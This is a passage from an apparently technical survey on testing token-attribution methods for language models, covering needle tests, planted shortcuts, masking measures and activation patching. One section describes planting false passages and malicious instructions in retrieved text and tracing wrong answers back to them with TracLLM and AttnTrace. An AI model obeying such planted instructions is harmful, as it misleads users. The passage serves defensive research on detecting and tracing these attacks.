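| AtMan | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO | 8.8 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 25.2 |

By this measure, every method on Mistral separated relevant tokens from distractors better at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000. The hit ratio on Mistral fell only because there were more distractors. The results for Llama are mixed. Four of the six existing methods did worse at 4,000 tokens than at 1,000, perhaps partly because prompts of that length are close to Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens.

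ABO still has an advantage after the correction, although its penalty term may account for some of it. The gradient methods performed poorly at every length. On Llama at 4,000 tokens, gradient × input scored distractors slightly higher on average than relevant tokens.

Averages still don't show whether "Yin" is near the top of the list. The same average can come from a few distractors with huge scores or from thousands with tiny ones. A ranking measure, such as the password's mean reciprocal rank, would distinguish these cases and would not change if the scores were squared. Zhang and colleagues report no such measure for the needle test. Their heatmap for AT2 shows high scores on common words and punctuation in the unrelated prose, which suggests that the ranking is imperfect too.

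They do report one experiment that depends only on the order of the scores. On questions about several Wikipedia articles, they deleted the lowest-scored tokens first and checked whether the model could still answer. With half the tokens deleted, Qwen3-14B answered 81.7% correctly using ABO's ranking and 81.2% using AT2's. With 95% deleted, the figures were 51.2% and 36.2%. So ABO seems better at picking out the few most important tokens, though text cut this heavily is far from normal input.

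The hit ratio is more informative when scores are summed by passage, because small scores on thousands of distractor tokens can then make an irrelevant document look important, even if none of its tokens ranks highly.

### Whether the distractors are inert

The hit ratio counts any score on the unrelated prose as an error, because Zhang and colleagues assume that this prose does not affect the answer. They did not test this assumption, which they could have done by deleting paragraphs and recording the change in the probability of "Yin".

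The distractors' influence is unlikely to be exactly zero. Attention weights add up to 1, so each distractor can draw a little attention from the password. *Hidden in the Haystack* (2025) reports that how well models use a relevant passage depends on its position, more so for some passage sizes than others. Position could hardly matter if the surrounding text had no effect.

The prose may also affect the probability of many possible answers at once. Zhang and colleagues explain the probability of "Yin" by itself, so some of the weight on common words may reflect real influence that isn't specific to "Yin". Attributing the difference between the logits of "Yin" and "Vin" would cancel the influence they share. These effects are probably small compared with that of the password. They wouldn't justify ranking "the" above "Yin", but they could keep even a perfectly faithful method from reaching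 a hit ratio of 100%.

The needle test also uses only prompts that the model answers correctly. To test whether attribution explains errors, the planted cause must lead the model to the wrong answer.

### Shortcuts planted in training

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in text classifiers. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but has little to do with the task, such as judging a film review only by the phrase "3 out of 10".

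The researchers took reviews and online comments, inserted made-up tokens into copies of some of them, and labelled these copies according to the tokens alone. The copies enlarged each training set by 20%. There were three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one token gives the label by itself.
- **Token in context:** the token gives the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the label depends on which of two tokens comes first.

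They then tested the classifiers on new texts that all contained the shortcut. Classifiers trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained on the original data were 50% accurate, the same as guessing. This is strong evidence that the classifiers trained with the shortcut relied on the planted tokens.

The table shows results for IMDB film reviews. With one planted token, precision is the share of reviews in which that token got the highest score. With two, it is the share of the planted tokens that scored in the top two, averaged over reviews. The LSTM is an older type of network that processes text one token at a time.

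| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of vector | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Gradient, mean of entries | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Small choices had large effects. The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce a list of slopes to one score. The integrated gradients results use a special mask or unknown-word token as the baseline. With zeros as the baseline, integrated gradients got the same precision on BERT as gradient × input for every dataset and shortcut. This may be because BERT rescales its embeddings at the start, so shrinking them towards zero changes little for most of the path.

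Bastings and colleagues also report the mean rank, which is how far down the list a developer has to read to find all the planted tokens. This can differ between methods with similar precision. For the ordered pair in toxic comments, two ways of summarising the LSTM's gradients had precisions of 0.56 and 0.60 but mean ranks of 13 and 21. The second method often put one planted token near the top and the other much further down.

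In one variation, the researchers inserted shortcuts that contradicted the original label, so that a classifier following the shortcut would misjudge the text itself. The results were very similar, so at least for these simple cues, the methods located the cause of a mistake about as well as the cause of a correct answer.

### Whether people can find a planted fault

A high score for the planted cue helps only if someone notices it and draws the right conclusion. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) examined this with image classifiers. The researchers trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the background. The attribution methods generally highlighted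 the background.

They did worse on other faults. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the heatmaps for those images looked much like heatmaps from a network trained on the correct labels. When they randomised the upper layers of a trained network, several methods produced almost the same heatmaps as before. One of these methods was a version of LRP, but not the version based on the epsilon rule, which AttnLRP also uses.

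In one study, 54 people saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions and heatmaps and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. The median rating for a classifier that relied on backgrounds was 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound one. Some people still recommended the faulty classifier. Participants firmly rejected classifiers with the other faults, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about.

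In those tests, the researchers knew which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where the user doesn't know. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, along with normal networks that ignored these cues. The methods could usually highlight the tag when an image contained it, but heatmaps of images without the tag gave little sign that the network was faulty. None of the methods reliably revealed that a network relied on the blurred background.

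The methods also highlighted tags that the network ignored. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for random images and 1 for identical ones. For dog breeds, integrated gradients scored 0.79 on the network that used the tag and 0.77 on the one that ignored it. The plain gradient scored 0.71 and 0.76, so its heatmaps matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored the tag. The gaps were wider for X-rays of hands, where integrated gradients scored 0.67 and 0.46.

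This study had 200 participants, and the researchers warned half of the groups about possible false cues. People who saw heatmaps made from averaged gradients gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3, with or without the warning. People who saw only predictions gave it a median rating of 4. The heatmaps made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier.

### Tracing a wrong answer to a planted passage

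Newer experiments plant the cause of an error in a language model's prompt. Many systems search a collection of documents and paste the results into the prompt, so one bad document can produce a wrong answer. Google's AI search summaries once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because the retrieved text included a joke from Reddit. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to motivate a method for finding the responsible passages.

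TracLLM divides the text into groups of passages, scores each group and keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups. It then splits each one in half and repeats the scoring and selection until $K$ single passages remain. It can score groups with a modified Shapley value that averages only the largest effects, for example the top 20%, from the different orders in which passages can be added.

This change helps with repeated facts. With five outdated help pages, each page has a Shapley value of only 1/5, because it changes the answer only when it comes first, which happens in a fifth of all orders. But the average of the largest 20% of its effects is 1. TracLLM gives up completeness to make repeated causes easier to see. Taking the largest effects may also inflate the scores of passages whose measured effects are noisy.

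Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on false passages written to make a model give a chosen wrong answer. TracLLM found 89% of the passages planted in one question dataset, Natural Questions.

Much of the same team then developed *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a faster method based on attention. It averages the attention from the answer to the most-attended tokens of each passage and ignores the other tokens. It repeats this on random selections of passages, because passages that support the same answer divide the attention between them. On HotpotQA prompts with planted malicious instructions, 95% of the passages AttnTrace returned were malicious (precision), and it found 95% of the malicious passages (recall). TracLLM scored 80% on both, and took over 100 seconds per case compared with about 10 for AttnTrace.

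So attribution can trace some errors in long prompts to their source, at least at the level of passages. But this task is easier than ordinary debugging in several ways. Attackers write the planted passages specifically to control the answer, and the method has to find a whole passage rather than a token. Precision and recall are also equal whenever a method returns exactly as many passages as the attacker planted, a number a real investigator wouldn't know.

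The ground truth is also less reliable than in the shortcut experiments. If an attacker plants several false passages, the model may rely on only some of them. A faithful method would then give the others low scores, and the test would count those low scores as misses. A 15-point difference between two methods on the same prompts is still informative, but the 11% that TracLLM misses on Natural Questions may not all be mistakes.

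### From planted causes to natural errors

Failing to find a planted cause is strong evidence against a method, provided the experimenters have confirmed the cause. If gradient × input can't find a token that determines BERT's output, a developer has little reason to trust it on BERT when the cause is unknown. Success is weaker evidence, because it may depend on the planted cause and the model.

Even among planted cues, an attribution method that works well in one test can do poorly in another. In the shortcut experiments on the LSTM, gradient × input found every shortcut that consisted of one token, but its precision on IMDB was only 0.35 when the label depended on two tokens. The magnitude of the gradient was the best choice for BERT, yet it barely distinguished relevant tokens from distractors in the needle test. The plain gradient's performance dropped similarly from BERT to Llama in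 the subject–verb test by Arras and colleagues.

Planted cues also tend to be stronger and more localised than natural causes. A password in one sentence fully determines the answer, and current models rarely miss it. *TimeStampEval* (2025) notes that OpenAI reported perfect recall for GPT-4.1 with a needle anywhere in a million tokens. But the cause of a natural failure in a long agent prompt may be spread over many steps. The planted passages most closely resemble natural errors like the pizza recipe, where one bad document supplied the wrong answer, so results are most likely to carry over to errors of that kind.

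Results from experiments with planted causes are least likely to carry over to neglect, the most common pattern among the failures that Tan and colleagues could explain. Almost all of these experiments test whether a method gives a high score to something the model used. To explain neglect, a method must give a low score to something the model ignored, and the false alarms on hospital tags show that image methods can fail to do this.

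A direct test would be to plant an instruction, keep the cases in which deleting it doesn't change the output, and check that the attribution method scores it close to zero. The method would also have to give the instruction a clearly negative score in cases where it did discourage the error, because a method that scored every instruction near zero would pass the first check.

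## Tests that mask the highest-scored words

When the cause of an output is unknown, researchers usually test attribution scores by removing the highest-scored words and running the model again. If those words caused the output, removing them should change it, and keeping only those words should preserve it. The test compares the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs, so it needs no answer key and works for wrong answers as well as right ones. Achtibat and colleagues used a version of it to argue for AttnLRP, and papers on newer methods still use it.

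### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two standard measures in 2020. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its answer after reading the text $x$, and let $r_k$ be the $k$ highest-scored words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in this probability after removing those words. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else:

$$\text{comp}_k = p(x) - p(x \setminus r_k), \qquad \text{suff}_k = p(x) - p(r_k)$$

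Faithful scores should give high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Suppose a classifier wrongly labels the film review "Hardly a dull moment" as negative, with a probability of 0.90. An attribution method ranks "dull" first and "moment" second. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Words, $k$ | Top $k$ words removed | Probability of "negative" | Only top $k$ words kept | Probability of "negative" |
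|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hardly a dull moment | 0.90 | (empty text) | 0.50 |
| 1 | Hardly a ___ moment | 0.60 | dull | 0.96 |
| 2 | Hardly a ___ ___ | 0.54 | dull moment | 0.93 |

For one word, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.96 = −0.06. The negative value means that the classifier gives the wrong label a higher probability when the input is "dull" alone than when it is the full text.

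The result depends on how many words the tester removes, so researchers repeat the test for several values of $k$. A plot of the probability against the number of words removed is a perturbation curve, and the area over the perturbation curve is the average drop. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, write it as

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[\,p(x) - p(x \setminus r_k)\,\big]$$

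In the example, this gives an average comprehensiveness of (0 + 0.30 + 0.36)/3 = 0.22. The same average for sufficiency is (0.40 − 0.06 − 0.03)/3 ≈ 0.10, where 0.40 is the drop from the full text to an empty one.

Sufficiency can provide some evidence of neglect, the pattern that is hardest to confirm from a heatmap. The correct reading of the review depends on "Hardly", but removing "Hardly a" only moves the probability from 0.90 to 0.93, so the word seems to have had little effect on the classifier's output. Comprehensiveness can't show this because it removes only the highest-scored words. It also misses words that made the output much less likely, such as an instruction against commas that lowered the probability of a comma but not enough to prevent it, because their negative scores put them at the bottom of the ranking.

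### The out-of-distribution objection

The classifier's training data probably contained no texts like "Hardly a ___ moment", so the masked text is an out-of-distribution input. The drop from 0.90 to 0.60 may come from the loss of "dull" or from the gap itself. The model's behaviour on the masked text may therefore be weak evidence of how it processed the original.

If the classifier tends to label broken text positive, removing almost any word will lower the probability of "negative", and poor explanations will look good. But removing the word that caused the mistake may change nothing if the classifier tends to label broken text negative, and a good explanation will then look bad.

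Comparing several methods on the same model helps, since each method's text can have the same number of gaps, but some gaps do more damage than others. Blanking an attention sink might disrupt the whole computation, so a method that ranked the first token highest could do well without identifying any relevant content. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, guard against such effects by never blanking special tokens in a test of factual recall. For reading comprehension and film reviews, they blank words only within the passage or review, so that the words just before the answer stay intact.

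### Training the model on gaps

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy for image classifiers, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They remove the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, train a new classifier on the altered images, and measure how far its accuracy falls. Because the new classifier is trained on images with pixels removed, such images are no longer out of distribution.

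But the new classifier isn't the model that the scores explain. If a film review calls the film both "dull" and "tedious", the original classifier may rely only on "dull". After researchers remove "dull" everywhere and retrain, the new classifier can learn to use "tedious" and be just as accurate, so researchers would wrongly conclude that "dull" didn't matter. Retraining a large language model for every attribution method would also be far too expensive.

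A cheaper alternative is to train one model to handle gaps from the start and then explain that same model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this part of their definition of faithfulness. They require two things of an attribution method:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict how the output changes under a given set of interventions, to within a chosen tolerance. If the scores predict a change of $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ in a logit and the actual change is $\Delta\ell$, then $|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$.
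- **Validity:** the model's training prepared it for the altered inputs that those interventions produce.

By this definition, gradients fall short on agreement, because they describe only tiny changes. Deletion tests on an ordinary model fall short on validity.

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds models to meet this definition. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore text after random tokens are replaced with a mask token. The share of masked tokens in training ranges from none to all. A token's attribution score is the change in the output's logit when the mask token replaces it. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the loss in capability appears modest.

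If the masked text is valid input for the model, the objection about broken text no longer applies, but how well the scores agree with the effects of masking still depends on which interventions the user includes. Steerling-8B's scores agree perfectly with the effect of masking one token. Like other leave-one-out scores, though, they can fail to predict the effect of masking two parts of the input together, as with the two outdated help pages.

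Training on masks also changes what a score measures, because the model may learn to infer a missing word from its neighbours. If its output for "New [MASK] Times" is much the same as for "New York Times", "York" will score close to 0 even if the model used the word when it was visible.

None of this directly helps with a model like Qwen3-0.6B, which was not trained with masks. Someone explaining why it wrote a comma can still change the prompt in ways that keep it ordinary, such as replacing "commas" with "emojis". Such a prompt is probably close enough to the training data to count as valid, although Madsen and colleagues' definition gives no precise test for this.

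### Soft masking

Soft masking tries to reduce the problem without any training. Zhao and Aletras introduced it in 2023, and Zhao and Shan adapted it to text generation in 2024. The test rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and uses each word's score as a probability, so the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. To measure sufficiency, it keeps a word with a score of 0.8 in 80% of random draws and blanks it in the rest. To measure comprehensiveness, it blanks that word in 80% of draws and keeps it in the rest.

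Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, set out the two resulting measures, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness. Both compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after masking, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p, p') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_t \big(\sqrt{p_t} - \sqrt{p'_t}\big)^2}$$

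This is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Let $D_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance after keeping words according to their scores, $D_{\text{remove}}$ the distance after removing them according to their scores, and $D_0$ the distance after blanking everything. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

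Higher is better for both Soft-NC and Soft-NS, unlike ordinary sufficiency. In the film review example, if "negative" and "positive" are the only outputs, $D_0$ is about 0.32. A draw that removes only "dull" has a distance of 0.26, which gives a Soft-NC of 0.79. A draw that keeps only "dull" has a distance of 0.09, which gives a Soft-NS of 0.74. The rise in probability from 0.90 to 0.96 improved the ordinary sufficiency score, but it lowers Soft-NS because the distance ignores direction.

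Soft masking is a weak reply to the objection about broken text. In the version that Huang and Chan describe, every draw sets some word embeddings to zero, so the model still receives text with gaps. Randomly varying where the gaps fall doesn't make them any more familiar to the model. Huang and Chan accept that such inputs may still differ from natural text.

One of their results suggests that the problem can be severe. Soft-NC exceeds 1 when removing some of the words shifts the output further than blanking all of them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, one of their two models had an average Soft-NC of 1.89 even when the scores were random numbers. Blanking random words therefore moved that model's output almost twice as far as blanking the entire input. Lost information can't easily explain this, because the blank input contains the least information.

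### Scores that keep more words

Huang and Chan mainly criticise soft masking for favouring methods with higher average scores. In a text of 100 words, a method with an average score of 0.2 keeps about 20 words in the sufficiency test, and one with an average of 0.6 keeps about 60. A model given 60 words will usually produce an output closer to its output on the full text than a model given 20, even if the second method is no better at identifying which words matter.

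They showed this on IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. The table includes Grad-ELLM, their own attribution method. Value zeroing measures the effect of removing a token's contribution to attention, and DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a reference input.

| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
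| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores came second on Soft-NS, ahead of every established method, which makes the uncorrected measure very hard to defend. The evidence about Soft-NC is less clear. Soft-NC removes as many words as Soft-NS keeps, so random scores removed the most words, yet they did no better than integrated gradients. Something other than the number of words removed must explain Grad-ELLM's higher Soft-NC.

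The correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. It raises each score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 have an average of 0.6. Raising them to the sixth power gives about 0.53, 0.26, 0.004 and 0.001, with an average of 0.2. The order of the words stays the same, but the relative sizes change a great deal, so the corrected test no longer examines quite the scores that the method produced. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of $\pi$ between 0.05 and 0.95, with 15 random draws each, and report the area under the resulting curve.

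### Results after the correction

The corrected test covered five datasets and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. No method dominated on sufficiency. On each model, seven of the eight attribution methods had averages within 0.02 of one another. All seven beat random scores by at least 0.06, so the test can distinguish attribution methods from random scoring but barely from one another.

On comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models. But on one model, random scores averaged 0.779, higher than attention (0.768), value zeroing (0.766) and ReAGent (0.761), a method that replaces words with plausible alternatives. On the other model, random scores beat gradient and gradient × input. Either these established methods are no better than chance at finding the words that matter, or the test fails to detect that they are better.

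Grad-ELLM's lead is also fragile. On one model, it averaged 0.520, compared with 0.517 for DeepLIFT. On the other, it led by 0.919 to 0.887, but mostly because of BoolQ, the dataset on which random masking had such a large effect. On the remaining four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.550, below DeepLIFT (0.552), attention (0.567) and value zeroing (0.568). Huang and Chan also tried several options for how many layers Grad-ELLM combines and kept the one that scored best on these same measures for each dataset and model, but they ran most of the rival methods with default settings.

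On SST2, a set of short film-review sentences, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept between 50% and 65% of the words. Huang and Chan are unsure whether the model needs that much context or the methods put the top few words in the wrong order. The test offers the least support for the top of the ranking, which is the part a developer relies on when looking at the five darkest words in a heatmap.

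Huang and Chan ran the test in two ways. With dynamic attention, the model recalculates its attention weights for the masked text. With fixed attention, it reuses the weights from the original text, so a change in the output comes mainly from the loss of the masked words' content. Suppose a chatbot's prompt contains two copies of an outdated returns policy, and the model attends almost entirely to the first. If the test masks the first copy, dynamic attention lets the model attend to the second and give the same wrong answer. Fixed attention prevents this switch, so the output should change. Fixed attention is therefore closer to a test of what the model used on the original run, while a user who edited the prompt would see something closer to the dynamic result.

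The results depended on whether attention was fixed or dynamic. With fixed attention, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and the plain gradient did well on sufficiency, and no method dominated on comprehensiveness. Grad-ELLM had led on both models with dynamic attention, but with fixed attention it came seventh on one of them, out of nine methods including random scores. CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants, might also do better with fixed attention, but Huang and Chan did not test it.

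They also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore words strictly in order of their scores and check whether the predicted label flips. Grad-ELLM came third in deletion on both models, but seventh out of nine in insertion, ahead of only ReAGent and random scores. Huang and Chan attribute the weaker results to its dense heatmaps, in which a little noise can change the words' ranking. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, argues more generally that no single evaluation measure is enough for every task.

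### Three recent methods and their claims

Grad-ELLM is one of three 2026 methods whose developers report the best results on masking tests. For each layer, it multiplies the content attention draws from a token by the gradient of the output with respect to the attention result. It weights the product by a smoothed version of the attention and sets negative totals to zero.

HETA, which Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, developed, combines three quantities:

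$$R_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ estimates how much of token $i$'s content reaches the output position through attention. $S_i$ measures curvature, or how quickly the slopes change as the token's embedding changes. $I_i$ is the change in the output probabilities when the method masks the token. Pramanik and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

They add curvature to deal with saturation, but curvature can vanish where the gradient does. One of their examples is $\log(1 + e^z)$ for very negative $z$. At $z = -10$, its slope and curvature are both about 0.000045. In such cases, the masking term would have to detect the token's influence.

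Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), from Jantsch and colleagues, starts with the stored vector for the target token and passes it backwards through the network. A token's score is the product of its embedding and the vector that reaches that embedding. LTP is closely related to AttnLRP. It uses the same softmax rule and, by default, gives half the weight in attention to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, the same proportions that AttnLRP's equal splits produce.

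The table compares each method's reported scores with the best rival score in the same test. The HETA results are for GPT-J.

| Method | Models | Datasets | Measure | Method against best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | IMDb, SST2, BoolQ, TellMeWhy, WikiBio | Corrected Soft-NC, average for each model | 0.919 against 0.887; 0.520 against 0.517 |
| Grad-ELLM | Same | Same | Corrected Soft-NS, average for each model | 0.487 against 0.505; 0.454 against 0.467 |
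| HETA | GPT-J 6B, Phi-3 14B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-3B | LongRA, TellMeWhy, WikiBio | Uncorrected Soft-NC | 10.3 against 2.05; 9.2 against 1.89; 3.80 against 1.91 |
| HETA | Same | Same | Uncorrected Soft-NS | 2.31 against 0.50; 2.04 against 0.36; 2.20 against 0.83 |
| LTP | Llama-3.1-8B and five others | Known 1000, SQuAD, IMDb | Recovery minus disruption, Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1 against 19.6; 74.8 against 72.4; 30.2 against 11.9 |

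Recovery is the area under the curve of the correct answer's probability when the test keeps only the highest-scored tokens. Disruption is the same area when the test blanks those tokens, so recovery should be much larger than disruption. TellMeWhy contains questions about why characters in short stories acted as they did, WikiBio contains biographies for the model to continue, and LongRA places distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo".

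None of the three papers tests either of the other two methods, so they provide no basis for ranking the three. The scores also cannot be compared across rows, even when the measures have similar names. The formula in Huang and Chan's paper always gives a Soft-NS between 0 and 1, but Pramanik and colleagues report values up to 2.60 for HETA and below 0 for some competing methods, so they must have used a different formula or scale.

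HETA has the largest margins, but they are also the least certain. Pramanik and colleagues used the uncorrected measures, on which random scores can beat most established methods, so part of the lead may reflect higher average scores. HETA also masks each token when calculating its scores, so it directly uses information about the kind of change the test makes. In a separate test, Pramanik and colleagues pair an irrelevant story with a science passage and subtract the story's share of the attribution from the passage's share. The shares add to 1, so the difference cannot exceed 1, yet they report 4.80 for HETA on GPT-J. HETA's advantage on this test is hard to interpret until they clarify the scale.

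LTP's evidence is easier to interpret, although Jantsch and colleagues blank tokens with zeros and acknowledge that this may create out-of-distribution inputs. LTP has a large advantage on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. On SQuAD, whose questions usually depend on a short span of text, it narrowly beat the average of the model's attention weights. The main comparison of token scores omits AttnLRP, which would have been the most informative method to compare because it is so similar to LTP.

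For explaining errors, the sign of a score matters as much as its size. Grad-ELLM gives a score of 0 to any word whose influence was negative, so an instruction not to use commas would look the same whether it discouraged commas or the model ignored it. HETA's scores are never negative either, but they measure the strength of an influence in any direction, so an instruction that discouraged commas could look like a cause of the comma. LTP keeps the sign, and it could also explain the difference between two logits by starting from the difference between the two tokens' vectors. The masking tests in these papers do not examine whether a method correctly handles words that made the output less likely.

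### The same measures on pruned models

Tropeano and colleagues studied how pruning a model affects comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Pruning removes parts of a model to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs. They removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five models with 32 or 36 layers each, starting with the layers that changed their input least. They then used LIME and a sampling method for Shapley values to explain 200 texts from each of eight datasets.

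Removing up to eight layers often left accuracy close to its original level. Comprehensiveness tended to fall as more layers were removed, but it also fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not. The table shows LIME's results for Llama-3 8B on BoolQ.

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
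| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 12 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.123 |
| 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

Removing one layer made LIME's explanations look far less faithful, and removing three more reversed most of the drop. The same dip appears on other datasets, such as OpenBookQA, where comprehensiveness fell from 0.237 to 0.176 and then rose to 0.244. It is hard to see why explanations would be so much worse for a model with one layer missing than for a model with four missing, so these swings may reflect the measurement more than LIME.

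Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning can make explanations less faithful, but point out that both measures depend on the model's confidence. Masking can't lower an answer's probability by more than its starting value, so a model that starts at 0.55 can't show as large a drop as one that starts at 0.95 can. Pruning often reduces confidence, so comprehensiveness can fall even if LIME still identifies the right words.

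Tropeano and colleagues' comparison with human judgement suggests that this happens. Four annotators marked the relevant words in a small sample of texts, and the overlap between these words and the top-scored words stayed fairly stable as layers were pruned. They suggest that pruning mostly preserved the ranking of the words. If so, much of the change in comprehensiveness came from how the pruned models responded to missing words. A difference in comprehensiveness between two models is therefore weak evidence that one model's explanations are more faithful, even when the attribution method and the texts are the same.

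## Experiments that intervene inside the model

Masking tests can show, at best, which words mattered, not how the model used them. To distinguish between the two ways of adding 36 and 59 described earlier, a researcher has to change something inside the model partway through its calculation. For example, if the model computes the last digit separately, changing that digit inside the model should change the last digit of the answer but not its approximate size.

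### Activation patching

The standard experiment of this kind, activation patching, copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. It needs two prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used pairs such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:", which should produce "Spain" and "China". Here the first is the clean prompt and the second is the corrupted prompt. The experiment has three steps:

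1. Run the model on both prompts and store the internal states from the corrupted run.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt again, but overwrite one state, such as the hidden state for "Barcelona" after layer 10, with its counterpart from the corrupted run.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and measure how the output changes.

Suppose "Spain" leads "China" by 6 logits on the clean prompt but trails by 5 after the patch at layer 10. At that layer, the patched state held most of the model's information about the country. If patching the same position after layer 25 leaves the lead at 6, the model had already moved that information to other positions by then. A heatmap of the input can't show when this happens.

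Copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether that state is necessary for the answer, and copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. In both cases, the model produced the inserted state on ordinary text, which avoids the artificial zeros of many masking tests. However, the resulting mixture of states from two prompts may still never occur in normal use.

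Like leave-one-out, patching one state at a time can miss parts of the model that duplicate each other. Kramár and colleagues note that later parts can also compensate for a patch, so a part that did contribute looks unimportant.

Each patch also needs its own run. Testing every neuron at every position of a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion runs for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Patching whole hidden states, one per layer and token, would still take 432,000 runs for a 36-layer model and a 12,000-token agent transcript.

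### Attribution patching and its blind spots

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an internal state $n$ and an output $f$, the estimate is

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n_{\text{corrupted}} - n_{\text{clean}}\big) \cdot \nabla_n f$$

with the gradient taken on the clean run. Apart from its sign, this is gradient times input with the corrupted state as the baseline. It therefore inherits the weakness of judging a large change by the slope at one point.

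The gradient estimate can be badly wrong for attention. Suppose the model is choosing between two positions, and the first has a raw attention score 10 higher than the second, which gives it an attention weight of 0.99995. Patching in the first position's key from the corrupted prompt lowers its score to 2 below the second's, and its weight falls to 0.12. If moving all the attention from the second position to the first adds 4 logits to the output, the true effect of the patch is $-0.88 \times 4 \approx -3.5$ logits. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, with a slope of 0.000045, so the estimate is $-12 \times 0.000045 \times 4 \approx -0.002$ logits. Ranking by estimated effect would therefore put this key near the bottom of the list even if it decides the answer.

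Kramár and colleagues found many misses of this kind among keys and queries in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They fix the problem by recomputing the softmax with the patched key or query and using the gradient only for the steps that follow. In the example, this gives the correct −3.5. Correcting all keys and queries together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

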